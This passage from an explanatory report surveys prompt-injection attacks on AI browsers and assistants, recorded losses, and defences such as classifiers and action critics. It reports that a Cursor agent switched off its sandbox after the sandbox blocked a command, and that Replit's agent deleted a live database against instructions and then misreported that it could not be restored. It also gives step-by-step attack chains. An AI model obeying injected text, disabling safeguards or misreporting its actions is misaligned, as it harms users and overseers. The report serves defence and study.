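The team reported its findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious web addresses and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says these protections reached all users before the findings became public, and that its own tests, which included variations on the original attacks, confirmed that the protections worked. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video.

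Nassi and colleagues estimate that a good set of protections would make the attacks "unlikely" and leave no scenario above medium risk. They assumed that an attacker would then need months of preparation, expert knowledge and a cluster of powerful processors. They didn't test this assumption, and they scored their own set of protections, which only partly matches Google's. The estimate is a reasonable target for designers, but Gemini users can't learn from it how safe the product became.

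### How a browser agent gets around the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy, which keeps websites in a browser apart, applies both between tabs and within a single page. An origin is roughly a website's address plus the protocol used to reach it. Many pages contain frames, which are rectangles that display content from another site, such as an advertisement. The visitor sees the page and the frame together, but neither site can read the other's content.

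An agent that views the screen as the user does also sees both. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), the Washington study mentioned earlier, examined what remains of the policy in that case. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave's Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas (with and without its agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet.

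The researchers built web pages with harmless facts about a person called Alice. They wrote on the outer page that she liked cats, and in a frame from another site that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the sites. Other pages were used to test whether the agent could read passwords, type into forms or follow instructions found on a page. Because agents don't always behave the same way, the team repeated each failed request at least three times in a new conversation, and counted the agent as able to do the task if it succeeded once.

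| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed into a page when the page's text said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after permission | Only after permission |
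| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas in agent mode had everything an attacker needs. The theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated on it has six steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page.
2. The page loads a frame from another site that contains private information.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
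4. The agent reads both sites and follows instructions hidden in the attacker's page.
5. It types the summary, including the private information, into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the data.

Today, this version would often fail at the second step, because sites with sensitive content commonly block other pages from embedding them or treat the visitor as logged out when embedded. The researchers also got the reverse attack to work, in which an attacker who controls the frame steals from the page around it. This is more worrying because a page with private information may well carry advertisements from elsewhere.

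This was the study's one full demonstration, and the team used its own test pages and a simplified injection. In the separate test of whether agents obey a page, the user asked the agent to take any actions the page specified, which makes the attack much easier. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't show an injection attack from start to finish. The objection has some merit, because the study shows clearly what Atlas did once it followed the page's text, but much less about how hard a real attacker would have to work to make Atlas follow it.

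In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found only the preconditions for an attack. These agents could read the other site's content and type into pages, but they refused to follow the simple instructions on the test page, and the team did not try to develop more sophisticated ones. The researchers did show what a successful injection might do in Claude for Chrome, which can run code inside any page. Claude followed instructions in a frame and changed the text of the surrounding page, but only after a researcher confirmed the action.

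Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude from this that in these four products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This follows even without a working attack on each product. Normally the browser's code keeps the two sites separate, and nothing written on a page can change that. When an agent can read one site and type into the other, the separation also depends on the model not copying data between them, which no training guarantees.

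A test by another team suggests that refusing a simple injection is weak evidence that a tool is secure. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX described BioShocking, a method that presents the attacker's request as part of a game with its own rules. All six AI browser tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). The tools that failed included Comet and Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX did not try to repeat the Washington theft, so nobody has shown all six steps on Comet. But Comet had the necessary access in February, and an injection worked on it in June.

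The more restricted browsers did better. Firefox sent its AI model only the text of the outer page, after the user clicked a button, and displayed the whole request in the chat window. Firefox, Brave, Edge and ordinary Atlas all left out frames, even those from the same site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. But Edge's Copilot was the only agent to read several tabs from different sites without asking. It couldn't type into pages, so an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

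The researchers informed all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the team calls thoughtful responses, and OpenAI declined the report. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. The project page that Roesner and Kohlbrenner maintain lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied. The paper twice lists it as not having replied, so that is probably correct.

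The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the project page recommends caution and warns particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can run code in web pages. Both suggest redesigning browsers to keep sites separate without relying on the model.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. But if an attacker's text gets into the notes or past conversations that an assistant draws on, it can affect later requests unrelated to the page or message it came from.

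The simplest form of this attack doesn't need an injection. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what animals Alice liked, and it listed seven, collected from different pages and conversations. If one of those pages had been malicious and named an eighth, Comet might have included it too. The researchers also describe a fake bank website with a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may no longer connect the number with the fraud. The bank example is hypothetical, but the researchers found the conditions for it in Atlas, Gemini and Comet.

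An injection can also store an instruction. In August 2026 the security firm Varonis published CoSnitch, a set of three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the researchers found the flaws largely by talking to Copilot. Each time it refused a request, it explained why, which helped them work out what would succeed. One result was a link that made Copilot run the attacker's request as soon as the victim clicked it. The request could also reach the victim's Gmail, Google Drive or calendar if the victim had connected them.

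An attacker could exploit the memory flaw with only a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, text on it could place the attacker's instructions in Copilot's permanent memory for that user. The instructions would remain after the user changed the password, ended all sessions and registered the device again. People normally take these steps when they suspect a break-in, because they shut out an intruder who has stolen a password or a session. They don't remove the instructions, which are stored among the user's own saved preferences and which Copilot applies each time the user logs in.

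Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft rated its severity 8.8 and eventually fixed it on its servers. A year earlier, Nassi and colleagues had proposed a stricter general rule for Gemini that would prevent an assistant from changing its long-term memory after using a tool that brings in outside data. This rule would block the attack whatever text the page contained, but it would also prevent the assistant from remembering something it had just read in an email when the user asked it to.

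### Ordinary bugs with an assistant behind them

Assistants also make familiar programming errors more dangerous. Gal Weizman of Forever Security demonstrated this in September 2026 with an attack he calls BragJack. It begins with a malicious browser extension, a small add-on program that the attacker must persuade the victim to install. Extensions have caused trouble for years, but the browser limits what each one can do. Weizman's extension had only common permissions to alter web pages and network requests.

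Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes how a malicious extension can take control of a browser's built-in assistant. The assistant takes commands from a page that the browser trusts, such as Google's page for Gemini. The extension inserted its own code into that page and could then give the assistant commands. In Chrome, this allowed it to read files on the computer and take screenshots, and potentially to use the camera and microphone. The extension's own permissions did not allow any of this, so it relied on the assistant's.

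The attack on Comet exploited a small mistake. Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity websites, including a test site that the company had protected less well than its main site. Weizman's extension removed a redirect that normally sent visitors elsewhere, inserted its code into the test site and took control of the agent. In his demonstration, the agent then opened the victim's email and sent a short summary of the messages to an address he had chosen. A similar error on an ordinary website might have exposed that site's data, but in Comet it exposed the mailbox, the browsing history and local files.

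Similar attacks worked on Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude extension for Chrome. In Edge, Weizman exploited a timing error when the agent switched from a mode for answering questions to one for taking actions. Google rated its flaw 8.8, and both Google and Microsoft released fixes. Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five flaws and knew of no real attacks using the method.

Training a model to distrust web pages would do little against BragJack, because the attacker's request comes through the channel for the user's own commands, not in content the model is reading for the user. A model that ranks instructions by source, as OpenAI trains its models to do, would give the request the same priority as the user's commands. The vendor has to apply a conventional fix and stop other programs from writing to that channel. Engineers can fix such errors completely, so in one respect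 BragJack is easier to deal with than EchoLeak, but each new assistant adds code that could contain more of them.

In October, Weizman's company published a second set of flaws, in the small browsers built into five AI tools for programmers. The vendors had relaxed some of the usual browser rules so that the AI could preview a programmer's work. In all five tools, a web page or a local file could get past the browser to the computer itself. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, clicking a link to a file in a malicious project let that file read the rest of the disk, including stored passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

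In a fourth product, Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked the programmer to approve the command with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, a protective barrier around running programs, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't succeed every time, and Weizman's version only opened a calculator. But a protection that the agent can turn off is of limited use against an attacker who controls the agent. Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after learning of it.

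Anthropic and Microsoft declined the company's reports about reading files, saying that their products ask programmers whether they trust a project before opening it. Anthropic accepted a report that another firm filed one day later. Weizman replies that programmers can't use an AI tool on a project until they mark it as trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust".

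## How much harm has been recorded outside research?

There are few documented cases of consumers losing money or data because an attacker manipulated an AI model. The largest known case involved a company's customer service agent, and many of its victims may never have used it. Most warnings about prompt injection rest on weaker evidence, and it helps to separate four grades:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
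|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | An attack can work under conditions the researchers chose | Whether it would work on a product in normal use |
| Patched product flaw | Users of a real product were exposed until the fix | Whether anyone exploited the flaw |
| Hostile text found in the wild | Somebody has tried to influence a model | Whether any model obeyed |
| Confirmed victim | Somebody lost data, money or an account | How many others did |

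EchoLeak and the calendar attacks on Gemini were patched flaws, and the browser theft was a demonstration on the researchers' own pages. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness they found in the app of Bunq, a consumer bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker transfers two cents to the victim and writes an injection in the description field. When the victim asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and can deliver a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The two testers, whose company sells protection for AI agents, describe a proof of concept and report no customer losses.

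### The study of 36 attacks

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They chose cases they considered prominent, including the calendar attacks, which one of them had helped to develop. They argue that prompt injection has become the first step of a longer attack that resembles malware, and they divide this attack into seven stages:

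1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past restrictions that would make it refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions outlast the conversation, in the assistant's memory or in a stored message or document.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
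6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, programs or people.
7. Action on the objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does other damage.

The team reports that at least 21 of the 36 attacks covered four or more stages, though the counts in the study's table add up to 22. No attack covered more than five. None of the three attacks from 2023 covered four or more, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then.

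The 36 cases are good evidence that attacks can do more as assistants gain memory and tools, but most were researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals are doing more harm. Even the case the team names as the first real financial impact, a $47,000 loss in November 2024, came from a public game in which players paid for a chance to talk a cryptocurrency agent called Freysa into releasing its funds.

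The count also depends on a broad definition of persistence. EchoLeak reaches four stages only because the definition includes a malicious email that stays in the mailbox until a search retrieves it. Excluding this kind of persistence would drop five of the 22 attacks to three stages.

### Hostile text on the open web

Google's security teams searched for planted injections in Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to distinguish text that was out of place from text in articles about prompt injection, and people checked the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent.

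Google's post doesn't give the counts behind this percentage, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale. The study searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. It confirmed 12,075 injections, including harmless ones, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

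They added about 3,300 injections from two search services for internet-connected machines and sorted the total of 15,387 by purpose. Some have more than one:

| What the injection tries to do | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
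| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common wording is a command to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators placed about 80 per cent of the injections, and the main targets were programs that collect website content. Most of this text is therefore part of a dispute over automated copying and isn't aimed at people who use assistants. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted the model's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets.

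Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away and advice on how to summarise a page. One page was designed to trap agents with an endless stream of text. A few injections were designed to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google considered the deletion command it examined unlikely to succeed, and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

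Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed such text, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The highest rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Both searches relied on known phrases, and neither covered private email. They would have missed an injection like EchoLeak's, which never mentioned AI. The results suggest that crude attacks on users were rare on the open web that winter, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

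### Injections with a criminal purpose

Some of the text that researchers found later in 2026 was clearly meant for fraud. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site, found by the security company Zscaler, that claimed to offer a software library for programmers. Its hidden text contained instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency, along with the code for the transfer. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could make payments, and four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received money, but no payment matched the requested fee, so there is no proof that a real user's agent paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

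Fraudsters have also begun to write phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes messages found by the security company Barracuda. One had a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for an assistant. Another contained instructions for any AI summarising the message to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who relied on that summary might then send money to the attacker. Arntz names no victims, and whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the email program prepares the message.

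Litigants have also tried prompt injection. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil in which lawyers told the court's AI system to contest their claims only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court didn't use AI to review filings, but it withdrew his right to file electronically.

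A large company has sent such text to its customers. In December a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was sending his AI agent instructions instead of ordinary results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text included requests for his login name, his public internet address and the agent's instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

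### Confirmed losses

The largest confirmed case is the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, reports the company's figure. The assistant could change the email address on an account and reset its password. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how attackers used this:

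1. The attacker used a service that made their location appear close to the account owner's.
2. They asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
3. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address, followed by a link for resetting the password.

When Meta also required a video selfie, attackers reportedly generated one from the victim's public photos. They took over the Obama White House account and sold sought-after short usernames, including two reportedly worth more than $1 million together. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) notes that researchers disagreed on whether two-factor login would have stopped the thefts.

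Hardy's "confused deputy" describes this better than "prompt injection", the term The Decoder uses. The attackers used the customer channel to ask for something the assistant had permission to do. They hardly needed to deceive the model, because the software around it didn't require confirmation from the old email address. A human support worker with the same powers and no such check might have made the same mistake.

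The documented financial losses mostly involve cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a transfer once an agent has made it. In May 2026 an attacker asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot, a trading agent. The translated message was an order to transfer tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that a wallet associated with Grok lost around $200,000.

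Later that month, attackers exploited the link between the same two systems to empty 14 wallets on Bankr, the platform behind the agent. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates the loss at at least $170,000 and reports that Bankr promised full compensation. The article calls the wallets internal but quotes a security researcher who says they belonged to users. If he is right, this is one of very few documented cases in which consumers lost money through a manipulated agent. The accounts of both thefts come from minor outlets, so the details are less certain than in the Instagram case.

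None of these losses involved an assistant in a browser, email program or office suite.

### Damage without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed and exposed data when nobody was attacking them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

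The second case happened inside Meta. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a March 2026 report that one of the company's in-house agents had caused a critical security incident, exposing sensitive user data to unauthorised people.

Accidents like these need only two of the four conditions for an attack. The agent must have someone's authority, and its output must be able to change or reveal something. An agent that never reads a stranger's text can therefore still do serious damage. Limiting an agent's authority helps against both accidents and attacks, since a coding agent without access to the live database can't delete it. Detecting injections would not have saved Lemkin's data, because the incident didn't involve one.

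Attacks differ from accidents mainly because an attacker chooses the target and can repeat whatever works. An accident is less likely to hit the most valuable data, and the user may notice it sooner because no one has instructed the agent to hide it. But the two can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person, investigators need a record of its context to find out whether hidden text caused this.

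### Two readings of a thin record

People may have overstated the threat so far. Researchers have published working attacks since 2023, yet the web scans found few serious attempts, and Microsoft knew of no customers attacked through EchoLeak. Criminals may have easier options, such as ordinary phishing, which still works and doesn't depend on which assistant the victim uses or what that assistant is allowed to do. Google's explanation is that injection used to be difficult and that compromised models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. It expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

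The other reading is that many attacks go unseen or unreported. A theft can leave no sign that the user would notice, as with EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. Vendors can see more, but they may miss an attack or choose not to disclose it where no law requires them to. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Telegram users had been discussing the Instagram method since March. Meta disabled the functions involved only at the end of May, after attackers had stolen prominent accounts.

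An experiment by the security company Dragos shows how data theft can escape notice. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing traceable fake passwords and keys. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data leaked from at least three providers. Strangers tested some of the stolen keys within hours. The leaks occurred at the providers and did not involve prompt injection. The researchers could detect them only because they had planted the secrets, so an ordinary customer would have had no such warning.

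The second reading is more convincing for stolen data than for stolen money. People notice when they can't log in or their wallet is empty, which is what happened to the known victims. Widespread thefts of money through consumer assistants would probably have produced many complaints by now, even if the victims didn't know the cause. If an attacker copies someone's mailbox, the owner still has all their messages and may never learn of the theft.

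## How are AI systems used to police other AI systems?

Because data theft can go unnoticed, vendors can't rely on complaints to reveal an attack. They have to check what an assistant reads and does while it works, and there is far too much of both for people to check by hand. The large vendors therefore give much of this work to other AI models, in three roles:

| Role | What the model receives | What it produces | When it runs | What it costs |
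|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Emails, pages, files or the assistant's output | A score that leads to an alert or a pass | On each item, usually before the assistant acts on it | Some delay, plus false alarms |
| Action critic | The user's request and the action an agent proposes | Approval or rejection | Before the action takes effect | An extra model call, plus wrongly blocked actions |
| Automated attacker | A goal, and the responses of a test copy of the agent | New attacks | During development and testing | A great deal of computing, but no delay for users |

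Microsoft (2025) calls these defences probabilistic because they make attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. The company prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, but says nobody yet knows how to detect injections with that certainty.

### Classifiers that screen text

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories. To train one, developers collect examples of injections and harmless text, label them, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then scores a new email or web page by how closely its text resembles the attacks in the training examples.

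Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages, and updates it as new techniques appear. Developers who use Prompt Shields have to decide how their application should respond to an alert, for example whether to block the whole request.

Classifiers learn from known attacks, so vendors try to collect more of them. Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked an email assistant's defences, and it published the resulting 370,000 prompts. According to daily.dev, Google generates many artificial variants of each newly discovered attack and retrains its classifiers on them. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, any attack that succeeds against a current model goes into the library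 and informs the training of later models and safeguards.

A classifier can examine the main model's internal activity while that model processes the text, instead of reading the text itself. Microsoft's experimental TaskTracker does this, much like the probes of Ye and colleagues.

Vendors run these checks at different points. Microsoft's email security product, Defender, can stop a message before it reaches the inbox. Gemini checks files for suspicious links and prompts before it processes a request that refers to them. In Chrome, the classifier examines a page while the main model plans its next action, which saves time. An injection may therefore influence the plan before the classifier raises an alert, but the browser can still stop the action.

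### The threshold and the base rate

Someone has to choose the score at which a classifier raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Reducing both missed attacks and false alarms requires a better classifier or more information.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and reports measurements of its performance. In the first stage, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons at length before answering.

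| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The second stage cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40 but let through more of the dangerous ones. The drop in wrongly blocked actions makes the product much less annoying to use. The 17 per cent figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. Those cases were also accidents in which the agent did more than the user wanted, not attacks.

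Error rates don't tell anyone how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose a browser maker checks a million web pages and ten of them contain a hostile injection. The classifier detects 99 per cent of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
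| Hostile pages | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless pages | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

```
share of alerts that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) = about 0.1%
```

Suppose that ten web pages in a million contain an attack, which is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would then produce about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones per million pages. Catching every attack would hardly help, because it would add only a tenth of a true alert on average. For half of the alerts to be real, the browser maker would have to cut false alarms to about one harmless page in 100,000, and a threshold strict enough to do that would probably miss many attacks.

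The same classifier's alerts are much more likely to be real where attacks are common. If one in a hundred emails to a company's finance department were an attack, half of the alerts would be real. In a laboratory test where half of the samples are attacks, 99 per cent of the alerts would be real. A vendor could therefore report excellent test results for a classifier whose alerts are nearly all false on the open web.

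How much a false alarm matters depends on what the software does with it. Vendors have chosen quite different responses:

- Microsoft's Defender quarantines an email only when it is highly confident that the message contains an injection. Microsoft (2026) switched this on by default in July, but only for customers on certain business plans.
- Gemini leaves out suspicious files or messages and tells the user that it excluded some content. If everything the user referred to looks suspicious, it blocks the request. Google asks users to send feedback if they think Gemini made a mistake.
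- Anthropic's classifier adds a warning to the context, which tells the main model to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

A mistaken warning does very little harm, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold for issuing one than a company can for deleting or withholding people's email. But a warning is weaker than a block, because it only helps if it influences the main model more than the attacker's text next to it does.

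### Screening what leaves the system

A classifier can only judge the text it receives, and a well-written attack may contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. The email lists several ordinary tasks, along with a request to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", and says the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to do this. The attack worked half the time in tests with one particular user request.

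A classifier could recognise this email as an attack only if it had information about whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says filters on incoming text don't usually catch such well-developed attacks. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

OpenAI also uses a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when an agent's web request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. This check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection that makes an assistant recommend the wrong apartment, because that attack doesn't need to send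 data to anyone.

### A second model that judges actions

An action critic checks whether the agent's next step fits what the user wanted. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the one Google built into Chrome's agent. The main model, called the planner, reads the web pages and proposes an action. Before the browser carries it out, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic compares the action with the user's goal and approves or rejects it.

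Suppose the user wants to buy a T-shirt from an online shop. If the planner proposes clicking "Add to cart", the critic should approve. If an injection in a customer review leads the planner to propose sending the user's address to an unrelated site, the critic should reject the action, because buying a T-shirt doesn't require it. The critic then sends feedback to the planner, which revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

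The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, without the raw page, because the page is where the attacker's text is. If the planner has just followed an injection in a review, a critic that read the same review might follow it too, especially as both are Gemini models. Withholding the page prevents the attacker from addressing the critic directly, though it also removes context that would help the critic judge the action.

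Parker's qualification "directly" matters because the planner has read the page and composes the action, so an attacker can still influence what the critic receives. The critic also has less information to work with. If the user asks for the cheapest flight and an injection makes the planner identify an expensive one as the cheapest, the proposed purchase still appears to match the request. Such a critic should be better at catching actions unrelated to the task than bad choices within it.

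Google also uses a variant of the critic to decide whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent goes there. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same basic design for Chrome's Auto Browse, so Google kept it between the preview and the product. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes an action "instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Neither he nor Parker gives an error rate, so Parker's description of the critic as an extra layer of defence is easier to accept than Berschadski's claim.

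### What Anthropic's classifier leaves out

Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code follows the same principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where an injection would be. Anthropic also removes everything the agent has written about its own actions, because an agent that has gone wrong might produce a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had already approved the action.

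Suppose a file tells the agent to send a list of passwords to an outside web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent there. The drawback of withholding files is that the classifier can't trace where details came from. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

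When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's own account more influence. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Giving the classifier more careful instructions didn't fix this without causing other problems.

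The software sends only some actions to the classifier, to limit delay and cost. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, but commands, web requests and changes elsewhere need the classifier's approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the classifier uses a few extra tokens for each tool call, and that customers on those plans no longer pay for them.

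The same mechanism now checks actions in Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic offers on all paid plans. The classifier blocks an action, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, if it doesn't match the user's request. Otherwise the agent proceeds without asking, unless the user has turned off automatic approval. Anthropic reports that very few attacks succeeded in its own tests of the complete system.

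In both products, the classifier now makes a decision that users used to make. Claude Code's users had approved 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic says people stop paying attention after enough of them. The classifier is probably an improvement for someone who clicks "approve" without reading, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

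### Checking which instructions a model intends to follow

A research design called IntentGuard looks for the attack between the incoming text and the outgoing action. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, start from the observation that hostile text does no harm if the model ignores it. A professor's email with homework instructions may look like an injection to a classifier, but it only matters if the assistant is about to do the homework. IntentGuard therefore tries to find out which instructions the model is going to follow, in three steps:

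1. The program writes the first words of the model's reasoning, so that the model begins by listing the instructions it intends to follow. When the model finishes reasoning, the program makes it revise the list before it answers.
2. The program compares each listed instruction with passages in the context and finds the passage with the most similar wording.
3. If that passage comes from an untrusted source, such as a web page, the program either asks the user for confirmation or hides the passage and runs the model again.

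The model makes the list while producing its ordinary answer, so IntentGuard mostly adds just a few tokens, unless the program has to run the model again. The comparison took less than a tenth of a second. In tests without attacks, IntentGuard raised no false alarms and noticeably reduced the model's performance in only one of four settings. It also made attacks much less successful, including some that the team had tuned to get past it.

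This defence depends on the model accurately listing the instructions it carries out, because an attacker's instruction that isn't on the list will get past the program. Kang and colleagues compared the lists with what one of the two models did during attacks. The model carried out 10.9 per cent of all instructions without listing them, and these made up more than a third of the instructions it carried out. The figures include the user's own instructions, so they aren't rates of successful attacks.

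IntentGuard also treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, so it has to stop an assistant from completing the to-do list in an email, even if the user requested it. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the email as trusted.

### An AI attacker for testing

Classifiers and critics work while someone is using the product. Before that, vendors also use AI to find attacks that would get through. This automates red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

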